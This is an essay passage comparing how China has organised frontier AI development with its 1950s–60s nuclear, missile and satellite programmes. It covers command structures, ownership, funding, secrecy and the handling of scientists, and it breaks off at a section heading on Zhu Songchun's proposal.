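# How China has treated frontier AI, compared with its nuclear and missile programmes

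## What it would mean for China to treat AI as it treated the bomb

China calls its early nuclear weapon, ballistic missile and satellite programmes "Two Bombs, One Satellite". Secret state organisations ran them in the 1950s and 1960s under one central command. The Chinese leadership has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority since 2017, and Chinese developers now release models only months behind the best American ones. The question is whether the state has handled AI as it handled the bomb, or has left it to private companies that it guides, funds, regulates and increasingly restricts.

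To test whether China treats AI as it treated the bomb, an observer can compare who gives the orders, owns the laboratories, pays the bills, allots scarce materials, takes delivery of the product, keeps it secret and decides where the scientists live. China's handling of AI may match the weapons programmes on some of these points and differ on others.

### The models and the companies that make them

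A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) for training and running models. Training sets the model's weights, the parameters that determine its output for a given input. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that users can then modify the model and run it outside the developer's own service. Most of the well-known Chinese models are open-weight, so neither the company nor the state can recall them once the weights are released.

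Seven Chinese developers come up often. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model set off the largest one-day loss in market value for any company in US stock market history, that of the chip designer Nvidia. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, also make their own models. The other three are younger firms: Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models; and MiniMax.

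The field is wider than these seven. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, but only three US companies competing at the frontier. The number of Chinese companies is slight evidence against a single national project, because a government running one would more likely pool its best people and chips in one or two teams than let a food-delivery company train its own large model.

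*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by taking its score on a combined index of tests and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since because no stronger open model has appeared, so a figure of "about three months" rises and falls with each release. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one model ranked above it on another widely used index.

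Other measures give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. In October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, instead gives a performance gap of around 3 percent. A difference of a few points in score can represent months of work. On Raschka's figures, Kimi was 8 percent below the leader and three months behind.

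These figures compare only released models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Still, China's starting position in AI is very different from the one its weapons programmes had. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States.

### Talk of a threat and exceptional measures

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for moving an issue out of normal politics by presenting it as a grave threat. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an actor declares an urgent threat to the existence of something, and a relevant audience must accept the claim before emergency measures become legitimate. In the case of AI, a party leader might tell senior officials that an American lead endangers the party's rule, and obtain their consent to put the laboratories under state command.

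Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, argues for a looser test with three conditions. Someone identifies a threat that justifies a response; that person, or someone under their instruction, then changes behaviour; and they justify the change by pointing to the threat. Floyd drops the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat be existential. Dropping the audience requirement is useful when studying China, since outsiders can rarely see which audience mattered or whether it agreed.

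Security rhetoric and security measures do not always occur together. In June 2024 Xi Jinping urged scientists into battle on "the front line and main battlefield of international competition", a speech that Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, treats as the keynote of Chinese technology policy. The language is martial, but it concerns science and technology in general, describes a competition rather than a danger to the country's survival, and came during a period when regulators had eased controls on AI companies. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives, a kind of measure that can take effect without any official publicly naming a threat. In that case it would not count as securitization under Floyd's third condition, however much it resembled the treatment of a weapons scientist.

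A further difficulty, which Floyd concedes, is that outside liberal democracies it is hard to say in general what counts as exceptional. Floyd falls back on what most reasonable people would call exceptional, judging mainly by the harm or violence involved. In China even that may mislead. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, recall how readily the government wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, worth tens of billions of dollars, around 2021. Tutoring is not comparable to the bomb, so a harsh measure proves little by itself. The weapons programmes are a better baseline, because there China plainly did set ordinary arrangements aside.

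### Seven features of the weapons programmes

The table below breaks that baseline into seven features. A "yes" means AI matches the weapons programmes, a "no" means it looks like an ordinary commercial industry, and the middle column describes a mixed system. PLA stands for the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

| Feature | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A single command | One top-level body gives binding orders on AI to ministries, laboratories and suppliers | A central body sets goals and settles disputes, while ministries, cities and firms choose the projects | Separate agencies each make their own policy, and none directs development |
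| 2. State ownership of the work | State institutes or state firms build the leading models | Private firms build them, but state shareholders hold seats or vetoes that affect decisions | Private owners control the leading developers |
| 3. State money as the main money | The state pays most of the cost of frontier models | State funds and subsidies pay a substantial but minor share | Sales, parent companies and private investors pay nearly all of it |
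| 4. State control of the scarce inputs | The state allots chips and computing power by plan | The state subsidises compute or steers purchases, but firms still obtain most of it themselves | Firms buy what they want on the market |
| 5. The armed forces as first customer | Developers build for the PLA first, and civilian uses follow | The PLA buys or adapts models that firms made for civilians | The PLA makes no significant use of the firms' models |
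| 6. Secrecy and no public use | The state keeps the leading models and methods secret and bars the public from them | The public uses some models while the state holds back others, or the key methods | Developers sell to the public and publish weights or methods |
| 7. Control over the people who know how | The state assigns researchers to posts and forbids them to leave | Researchers choose their employers, but some need permission to travel or work abroad | Researchers change jobs and travel freely |

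State money, the third feature, is the weakest sign, because Chinese governments put money into almost every industry they want to grow. According to Williams, local governments supplied two-thirds of the country's science and technology funding in 2022, and the city of Hefei, which built up an electric vehicle industry in a similar way, runs twelve public investment funds for emerging technologies. State funding for AI would show that it matters to the state, but not that the state treats it as a weapon.

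Command, ownership and secrecy are stronger evidence that China is treating AI as it treated the bomb, since ordinary industrial policy does not fully require any of them. The fourth feature is hard to judge because China has only partial control. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, so Beijing can allot only what the country manages to buy or make. Even if the companies' models are not secret, the state could be running a hidden project alongside them, as it hid the bomb programme. However, it would need a reason to do so when private Chinese firms already publish models near the frontier.

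The comparison has known limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the differences they repeatedly identify. AI is software, while a bomb needs physical material that inspectors can find. AI also develops faster and has uses across the whole economy. Governments share no view of its dangers comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima, and private industry leads its development, whereas the state led early nuclear work. Hatz still defends the analogy because it can sharpen concepts, show which policies will fail and widen the range of options people are willing to discuss, none of which requires the two technologies to be alike. Most of that literature is about what rules the world should adopt. The question about China is narrower. It concerns how one state behaved in two cases, and there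 the contrast between private and state leadership has to be established rather than assumed. The breadth of AI's uses matters more. It makes "no" more likely on the fifth and sixth features whatever the leadership wants, because a government that kept a general-purpose technology from the public would give up most of its economic value.

### The rival account: a guided private industry

The main alternative to the bomb analogy is that AI in China is a private industry guided by the state. The state steers firms through funds, meetings, permits, procurement and informal instructions, without owning them. Williams describes this using the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei's image of a "bird cage", in which the state looks after the cage and feeds the new industries inside it, while older, low-technology ones lose their place.

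Singer and Sheehan add a theory of when the state tightens control. In their account, leaders give companies room to grow when they feel China is technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel it is strong. From 2017 to early 2020, there were few rules and heavy investment. A crackdown on technology companies followed, at a time when many in the party believed China had caught up in AI. Regulators then relented after the release of ChatGPT, the American chip controls and a slowdown in the economy. They issued a strict draft rule for generative AI in April 2023, but softened it in the final version in July after scholars objected and companies lobbied.

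The two accounts differ most clearly on that episode. If the leadership had been following the example of the bomb, it would have responded to the shock of a foreign lead by bringing the work together under state command, as it did with nuclear weapons when China had none. Instead, it relaxed the rules. But this is only one episode, and in late 2022 the economy gave the government reasons to be lenient that had nothing to do with AI.

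Tighter control since DeepSeek's success is harder to interpret. A state that was turning AI into a weapons programme would restrict exports and people, but so would a confident state in Singer and Sheehan's cycle. Their theory gives no firm forecast for this period, because they saw technological confidence rising while the economy stayed weak, the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions. The amount of restriction therefore cannot show whether China is turning AI into a weapons programme, and who commands, owns and pays for the work is better evidence.

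The main events run as follows. Most of the dates up to 2023 come from Singer and Sheehan.

- 2017: China publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims at global leadership by 2030.
- Late 2020: The crackdown on technology companies begins.
- March 2022: Rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
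- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- July 2023: China issues its Interim Measures for generative AI services.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- September 2025: Alibaba's Qwen overtakes Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on the Hugging Face platform.
- 16 October 2026: Beijing proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies, as reported in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).
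- 4 November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- 1 December 2026: Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, which scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

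## How the Two Bombs, One Satellite programmes worked

China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955 and exploded one in October 1964. No single body commanded the whole effort until November 1962, when China set up the Central Special Commission, which worked under Premier Zhou Enlai and could call on any ministry or province. By then China had relied on Soviet help for years, lost it, and argued over whether it could afford to continue.

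### An American threat and a Soviet partner

Mao Zedong dismissed the atomic bomb as a "paper tiger" in 1946. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that the head of his party's secret service still began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists then, especially those who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. The need for this knowledge became pressing in September 1954, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and the United States threatened China with nuclear attack.

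The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, treats that crisis as central to Mao's decisions. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China had to have the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied". This comes close to securitization, with the Politburo as the audience, but Mao said it fifteen months after the decision.

In October 1954 Mao asked the visiting Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev, taken by surprise, advised him to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, and offered only a small research reactor. Around the same time, Chinese geologists made progress in finding uranium. On 15 January 1955 the party's Secretariat heard reports from the geology minister, his deputy Liu Jie and the physicist Qian Sanqiang, and approved a weapons plan code-named 02. Five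 days later China and the Soviet Union agreed to prospect for uranium together. China would mine the ore using Soviet equipment and technology, and sell any surplus to the Soviet Union.

Soviet aid officially served peaceful purposes until 15 October 1957. In an agreement that day, Moscow promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, the gas to start up the enrichment plant, and sample missiles. Shen and Xia attribute the change to Khrushchev's need for allies, since rivals had tried to unseat him in June 1957 and Mao backed him at once. They infer this motive largely from the timing, but Moscow's position did change within weeks. In June the chief Soviet adviser could only tell Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of missile development, that he had to wait for instructions. On 22 July he told Nie that Moscow was willing.

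Soviet help had limits. Each Soviet bomb specialist could lecture only on their own part of a 1951 design, and the Soviet leadership refused to share a newer one. The R-2 missile that China received, an improved version of the German V-2, had already left Soviet service. Still, this was a large transfer of knowledge. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry, while the figure in Russian sources is 640 for the nuclear programme.

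In summer 1958 China shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to handle nuclear weapons. He withheld the teaching model in June 1959, and the last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960. The shelling explains this better than Mao's willingness to contemplate a nuclear war that killed half of humanity if socialism won, although *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) puts more weight on the latter. Mao had already expressed that willingness in Moscow in November 1957 and, as Shen and Xia point out, Soviet aid flowed smoothly for another year. His remarks may still have influenced how Khrushchev interpreted the shelling. Chinese leaders named their own bomb effort Project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal.

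### From several overseers to one commission

Meanwhile China had been building its own organisation, one layer at a time.

| From | Body | Task |
|---|---|---|
| July 1956 | Three senior leaders: Chen Yun, Nie Rongzhen and Bo Yibo | Oversaw nuclear work, with an office of the State Council (the cabinet) handling daily business |
| October 1956 | A missile research academy, later called the Fifth Academy, under the Defence Ministry | Developed missiles, with the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen as director |
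| November 1956 | Third Ministry of Machine Building, renamed the Second Ministry in February 1958 | Built and ran the nuclear industry; its Ninth Bureau, dating from January 1958, handled weapons research and design |
| 1958 | National Defence Science and Technology Commission under Nie | Oversaw the Second Ministry, the Fifth Academy and the test base at Lop Nur in Xinjiang |
| November 1962 | Central Special Commission under Zhou Enlai | Directed the effort across ministries and provinces |

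The bomb had formal priority well before 1962. TDHJ's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* recounts that guidelines of July 1958 put it ahead of every other reconstruction project. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming, ended in a famine in which at least 30 million people starved to death, but Zhao notes that lavish investment in the nuclear programme continued.

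In July 1961 the party leadership responded to the Soviet withdrawal and the economic crisis by narrowing the programme and giving more resources to what remained. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) lists the transfers. The Second Ministry received 86 senior scientists and engineers and 92 managers and officials. The Coal Ministry had to give up an experienced shaft-sinking team, the Electric Power Ministry a technical school, the Health Ministry about fifty doctors and medical researchers, and the trade unions a large sanatorium. Departments at two universities would train students for atomic work, and the ministry had first claim on the graduates. All its freight counted as military transport, to keep it secret and on time.

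China also narrowed the programme. An official history of the nuclear industry, available in English as JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), describes two routes to bomb material, one through enriched uranium and one through plutonium. When the Soviets left, the uranium plant at Lanzhou in Gansu province had most of its equipment, while the plutonium reactor had little more than a concrete base. The ministry put all its effort into Lanzhou and stopped building the reactor. The planners left the nuclear submarine out of the construction plan and kept only a small research team on it.

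Senior officials disagreed through 1961 and 1962 about whether to continue the programmes at all, and Zhao describes opposition among government officials as widespread. The leadership ended the dispute in November 1962 by creating the Central Special Commission. It had fifteen members: Zhou, seven vice-premiers including Nie, and seven officials of ministerial rank. The members included the officials who would have to give up factories and staff, which helps to explain why the commission could requisition them so freely.

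The commission, created in November 1962, settled large questions and broke deadlocks between ministries, while the Second Ministry ran the plants. It met too rarely to manage the work day by day, holding its ninth meeting in September 1964 and its fifteenth in March 1966. By the time it was created, workers had finished installing the main auxiliary systems at Lanzhou, so the hardest phase of construction took place under the older and looser arrangement. In a comparison of AI with the bomb, the absence of a supreme commission in a programme's early years is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

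### Uranium, from the ore to the test tower

The bomb needed uranium with a concentration of uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, above 90 percent. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent. China raised the concentration by gaseous diffusion. Workers turned the uranium into a corrosive gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumped it through membranes full of tiny holes. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move faster and pass through a little more often. Each pass raises the concentration only very slightly, so a plant links several thousand machines in a chain.

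Another ministry had already spent two years preparing the Lanzhou site for an aircraft factory. The two ministries agreed to hand it over in 1957, and construction crews came from 21 provinces, cities and regions. In December 1959 visiting Soviet specialists judged the main building too dirty for the machines and expected a delay of at least a month. The plant's leaders had more than 1,400 people wash and polish it for 24 hours, and the first machines went in on 27 December. The official history presents this as a triumph of Mao Zedong Thought. It mattered in practice because equipment was in place before the Soviets left eight months later, taking or burning some of the technical documents.

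A long repair job followed. Inspectors found 1,395 problems. Crews replaced more than 5,000 valves and sealed more than 10,000 leaks, because the gas corrodes metal when it meets moisture. The State Council ordered ministries to develop the parts the Soviets had not delivered. According to JPRS, 81 industrial units in 22 cities supplied more than 400,000 instruments and components, and 237 factories gave priority to another 14,000 pieces of equipment.

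The Soviet Union had also promised the first supply of hexafluoride. To replace it, two research institutes built crude production lines while a proper conversion plant was under construction. The staff called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse". The first line took three months to design and build, and the institutes produced usable hexafluoride in December 1960.

Some parts of the system were less well coordinated. Cao, Jin and Qian (2018), in *从分散研制到集中攻关* ("From scattered development to concentrated attack"), studied China's first domestically made enrichment membranes. Several organisations began the research separately, without exchanging information, before the leadership combined their work, an example of how secrecy could conflict with concentrating effort.

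By late 1962 the Second Ministry had a two-year plan to explode a bomb by 1964, and the Soviet start-up schedule for the Lanzhou plant was too slow to meet it. The plant's theorists revised the schedule to start the machines in nine groups but begin drawing off product after the fifth, which saved half a year. They predicted that the uranium would reach 90 percent enrichment on 14 January 1964, and at 11:05 that morning the operators opened the valves and collected it.

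Weapons designers had been working in parallel in Beijing. The nuclear weapons institute there had no test range, so it borrowed one from army engineers. The designers chose implosion, in which conventional explosives compress the uranium to set off a runaway chain reaction. They understood its basic physics by the end of 1962.

The chain of command for the test was very short. Zhou put the general Zhang Aiping in charge at Lop Nur, with a direct telephone line to Zhou's office. On 21 September 1964 Zhou wrote to Mao that the commission had met twice that month and needed an early decision on whether to test that autumn or the following spring. According to an extract from M. Taylor Fravel's book *Active Defense*, in ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, Mao preferred the earlier date because he saw the bomb's purpose as scaring people. Zhou restricted knowledge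 of the date to eight people and devised code words, calling the bomb "Miss Qiu" and the tower her "dressing table". On 16 October 1964 the device exploded with a force of about 22 kilotons, comparable to the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

The secrecy misled American analysts. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, written in July 1963, reported what analysts took to be a plutonium reactor at Baotou in northern China, but China's first plutonium production reactor was in Gansu and did not start up until October 1966. When fallout showed that the 1964 bomb contained uranium, American analysts could not explain where it had come from, because they thought the Lanzhou plant had not run long enough to produce it.

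### The missile, the hydrogen bomb and the satellite

Missile engineers launched a Chinese copy of the R-2 in November 1960, three months after the Soviet advisers left. Soon after the first nuclear test, the leadership set dates for the next three steps, and China met them all: a bomb dropped from an aircraft in 1965, a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

The missile test of 27 October 1966 was the most reckless of the programmes' tests, because the nuclear-armed missile flew over populated areas. Mao and Zhou authorised the launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, though American writers have sometimes blamed it on Red Guards, the student militants of the Cultural Revolution. Our China Story's *China's first nuclear-armed missile successfully detonated* traces the preparations to the commission's meeting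 in March 1966. China tested a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, thirty-two months after its first atomic test, and launched its first satellite on 24 April 1970.

### Closed sites and assigned careers

Most of the nuclear weapons work took place far from the cities. Its centre was Base 221 in the highlands of Qinghai. From the mid-1960s the state built further plants in remote inland areas because it feared attack. The official history concedes that planners overemphasised mountain sites, which made production awkward and life hard for the staff.

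The state chose researchers for these posts; they did not apply. In 1964 it chose Shijie Wei, a 23-year-old physics graduate, for Base 221, and he spent 26 years in the programme. In an autobiographical novel that Zhao reviews, Wei describes pay several times that of physicists outside the programme and access to Maotai, a rationed liquor. Zhao could not confirm every episode but finds that the main events match the historical record. Many children of the first generation grew up in closed communities and went to work in the same system. Even insiders knew only part of the work. A graduate student who joined the atomic energy institute in October 1964 celebrated the first test that month without knowing what his supervisor had contributed to it.

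The programmes depended on scientists who had trained abroad. In 1999 the government honoured 23 scientists for their work on the bombs, missiles and satellite. Nineteen of them had studied abroad, ten in the United States. Qian Xuesen had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Qian Sanqiang in Paris. Yu Min, a leading physicist of the hydrogen bomb, was one of the four who had trained only in China. Soviet teachers trained more scientists, and many Chinese nuclear physicists worked at the joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where China paid 20 percent of the costs.

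### What the programmes cost

No estimate of the effort's cost is very reliable. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, a US Army War College essay, Barnett (1966) added up the dollar cost of building and running the facilities a weapons programme must have, and compared the total with the price of complete industrial plants. This method needs a correct list of facilities, which American analysts did not have then.

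The CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* raises a deeper objection, that what American technicians would spend to reproduce a foreign plant may bear little relation to the labour and materials foreign technicians need, because their knowledge and industry are different. Even for France's enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, for which the government gave an official cost, unofficial estimates were about a fifth higher.

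The nuclear programme reportedly took more than half of China's defence research and development budget between 1965 and 1979. According to the American estimate of 1963, nuclear weapons and missiles were already drawing scarce scientists and engineers away from the rest of the economy.

The programme also harmed soldiers and civilians. Commanders never told the soldiers who supported the Lop Nur site about radiation, and when some later sought medical care, the authorities silenced them. The number of civilian victims is uncertain. The Japanese professor Takada Jun estimated that fallout killed at least 190,000 people, but Hui Zhang's recent technical history, which draws on the publications of Chinese weapons scientists, suggests that the largest bombs exploded 2,000 metres or more above the ground. Explosions at that height produce far less fallout than ground-level ones, so Zhao expects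 that Takada's estimate will need to be lowered substantially.

The staff suffered most from political persecution. In August 1966, early in the Cultural Revolution, Zhou drew up a list of people to protect, but it covered few of the weapons scientists. Yao Tongbin, a missile materials specialist, died in 1968 after Red Guards beat him, and the satellite scientist Zhao Jiuzhang killed himself the same year. Many researchers were now suspected of spying because of the foreign training that had made them valuable.

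Between 1969 and 1971, the campaign at the nuclear weapons facilities struck roughly 80 percent of managers and 90 percent of senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. By September 1971, it had reached more than 4,000 staff at the Qinghai centre. More than 310 were permanently disabled, over 40 killed themselves, and the authorities executed five.

The work slowed but did not stop. Builders broke ground on the submarine's prototype reactor in 1965, but two years later they had finished only the earthworks for its main building. The Central Military Commission then ordered everyone involved to cooperate, Mao sent troops to help, and the reactor ran in 1970. The leadership could still rescue a project while failing to protect its experts from ruin.

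### Why the programmes succeeded

Two recent Chinese accounts credit the programmes' success to the whole-of-nation system, which concentrates the country's money, people and institutions on one state goal. Jiang (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, likens industry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, universities, defence institutes and local bodies to five armies in one campaign. Chen (2025), in *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*, stresses how defence tasks shaped the growth of whole disciplines. Priority explains how Lanzhou obtained its 400,000 instruments in a hungry country, but national mobilisation alone does not explain why the plant worked, since the same leadership had also mobilised the whole nation for the Great Leap Forward, with disastrous results.

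Some foreign scholars therefore look at how the leadership treated its experts. Evan Feigenbaum, in *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003), and Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), both emphasise scientists' freedom to organise technical work by professional standards. Events at Lanzhou support them. During a national campaign for "technical innovation" in spring 1960, some people at the plant began removing electrical equipment to improve it. They stopped after Mao advised that a child must learn block characters before script. Later the plant's theorists rewrote the Soviet start-up plan, and the ministry approved their version after hearing the arguments. But scientists could not set the programmes' goals, and they kept their freedom over methods only as long as powerful patrons could defend it.

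Soviet help was critical at the start, but the Chinese did the greater part alone, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of *China Builds the Bomb*, the standard history by John Lewis and Xue Litai. Comparing the two routes to bomb material offers a rough check. The uranium route, for which the Soviets had delivered most of the equipment, produced bomb material in January 1964. The plutonium route, for which they left a concrete base, had no working reactor until October 1966. That gap overstates the value of Soviet equipment, because some of it reflects China's own decision to pause the reactor project. Soviet aid also cannot explain how quickly China developed the hydrogen bomb, which came seven years after the advisers had left.

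China also had the advantage that other countries had already done everything it was attempting. Its scientists knew that an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb, a long-range missile and a satellite were all possible, and Soviet lectures had given them the outline of a working bomb. But every government knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb could be built, and only four countries tested one before China did. Earlier successes seem to have mattered mainly because they made it useful for the central leadership to give the programmes priority. Planners who know what the finished product must do can work backwards to the factories, materials and specialists it requires.

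### The conditions behind the model

The leadership could set a clear goal, such as a nuclear explosion by 1964, and everyone would know whether it had been met. That made it reasonable to halt the plutonium reactor and the submarine to concentrate on one plant. Dropping alternatives would have been a much larger gamble if nobody had known which design would work or what the result would be used for.

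The state was also the only customer for the weapons, so the Second Ministry did not have to find out what buyers wanted or compete on price. BICC, a German research institute, finds that civilian goods had reached no more than 5 percent of the nuclear complex's output by the end of the 1970s. With so little civilian business, the complex lost few sales to secrecy.

The ministry also did not have to compete in a market for the things it needed. No private laboratory could offer Shijie Wei a better job, and no supplier could sell its instruments to a higher bidder. The leadership took what the programme required from other parts of the planned economy, and those parts bore the loss. The "new" whole-of-nation system that China promotes today has to work with companies that have customers, investors and competitors. The nuclear industry began to face such pressures in the 1980s. From 1981 it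 sold low-enriched uranium abroad, and the engineers at Lanzhou, who had once raced to produce any bomb material, were working to lower the cost of the uranium.

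## Who directs AI policy in China, and whether a central AI project exists

In March 2023 the Chinese Communist Party announced a Central Science and Technology Commission, AI's closest equivalent to the commission Zhou Enlai ran for the bomb. Its director, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. The commission can choose national research projects and deploy state laboratories. No public evidence shows it telling private developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot what to build.

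### From the Politburo to the provinces

Cheung (2025) argues in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that this commission brings Chinese science policy almost back to its Cold War origins. The commission replaced four smaller coordinating groups, and the science ministry serves as its permanent secretariat. It prepares strategies for the Politburo Standing Committee to approve. By early 2024 it had met three times, about once every three months, close to the pace of Zhou's commission in the two years before China's first nuclear test.

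The new commission covers a much wider field and shares more of it with other bodies. It oversees all civilian science, from quantum computing to mineral exploration. A group under the Central Military Commission handles defence research, and a third body handles technology with both civilian and military uses. Cheung also stresses that the science system below the new commission is far larger, more commercial and more closely tied to other countries than the one Zhou ran.

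Events in 2025 show how instructions on AI pass down from the top leadership. In April, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China must "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In June, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met to study Xi's instructions and told its units to plan for general and industry-specific large models. In August, the State Council issued the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption and government. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, treats this rapid sequence as evidence of growing central control.

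The AI+ plan's headline targets are for the use of AI: new smart devices and AI agents are to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials and companies can pursue such targets in many ways, whereas the Second Ministry's two-year plan of 1962 had to produce a nuclear explosion. In a passage of his April speech that Johnson quotes, Xi even called for an innovation system led by enterprises.

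The table sets out who can direct whom. The last column is partly inference, because the party publishes little about how the commission works.

| Body | Part in AI policy | Whom it can direct |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo and its Standing Committee | Set the general line and approve strategies | All party and state bodies |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Chooses national research tasks and major projects | National laboratories; ministries and provinces, through the party |
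| Ministry of Science and Technology | Runs the commission's daily business and funds research | State institutes and grant holders |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes AI in manufacturing | Its own units; private firms mainly through funds and standards |
| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission | Oversees the central innovation consortia | Large state-owned companies |
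| Cyberspace Administration of China | Approves AI services for the public | Any company that wants to offer one in China |
| Provinces and cities | Write local plans, found institutes and pay subsidies | Local state institutes; firms that apply for money |

Whether any of these bodies can give a laboratory orders therefore depends mostly on who owns it. The clearest formal power over private developers is the Cyberspace Administration's power to hold back a product, which does not extend to what a company trains next. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for permission to offer it to the general public, according to *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

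Informal pressure is harder to trace. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, notes that developers talk regularly with regulators and would probably seek their approval before releasing a dangerous model. The leadership was able to wreck the tutoring industry, so it could presumably take control of a software company too. So far it has largely let ministries, cities and firms choose AI projects, which makes AI a mixed case on the question of central command.

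More than ten provinces had set up their own science commissions by mid-2024, many of them led jointly by the provincial party secretary and the governor. Provinces often run their AI programmes through competitions. At a contest in Anhui in December 2023, over 300 project teams competed for financing and publicity, and some winners could receive provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up locally. A contest in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 enterprises. A start-up can use one province's offer to seek better terms from another, which no supplier to the bomb programme could do. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls this kind of arrangement "managed pluralism".

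The current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, is the first since large language models became popular and the United States imposed its chip controls, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). In July 2026 Ding told China's two national academies that reaching the plan's goals would take a "new system to mobilize resources nationwide", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). The wording recalls the nuclear weapons programme, but in that speech Ding described AI as a tool for speeding up research in other fields.

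### Mobilisation by bids and partnerships

Ding was referring to the new whole-of-nation system, which the party adopted at a Central Committee meeting in October 2019 and spelled out in a resolution of September 2022. Under the old system, the state usually gave a project to a single research organisation and supplied everything it needed. Cheung, drawing on Chinese analysts, writes that teams now come from several industries and compete for the work, and that part of the money is supposed to come from the market. The Chang'e 4 Moon mission, for instance, accepted research bids from institutions outside the space industry.

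The usual vehicle is an innovation consortium, a group of companies, universities and institutes that share the work, the results and the risks. A 2021 law requires the state to "encourage" them to form such groups through market mechanisms. Thousands of consortia exist in the provinces, and most are loose alliances that local organisations set up for commercial reasons. Others link companies with basic research to bring new discoveries into production.

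About two dozen consortia operate at the central level, and most of these are much closer to the model of the nuclear and missile programmes. Central agencies decide to form a consortium, assign it a task and put a state-owned company in charge, which would find it hard to refuse. But a private firm that joins keeps its staff, customers and shareholders, whereas in 1961 ministries had to give up staff to the bomb programme.

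The central consortia cover fields such as industrial software, machine tools, carbon fibre and computing networks. Computing networks are the closest of these to AI, but none of the consortia that Cheung names trains frontier models. The state has used its most command-like instrument on industrial bottlenecks, of which chipmaking matters most for AI, and has left the models to companies that were already making them.

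### Zhu Songchun's proposal to copy the bomb

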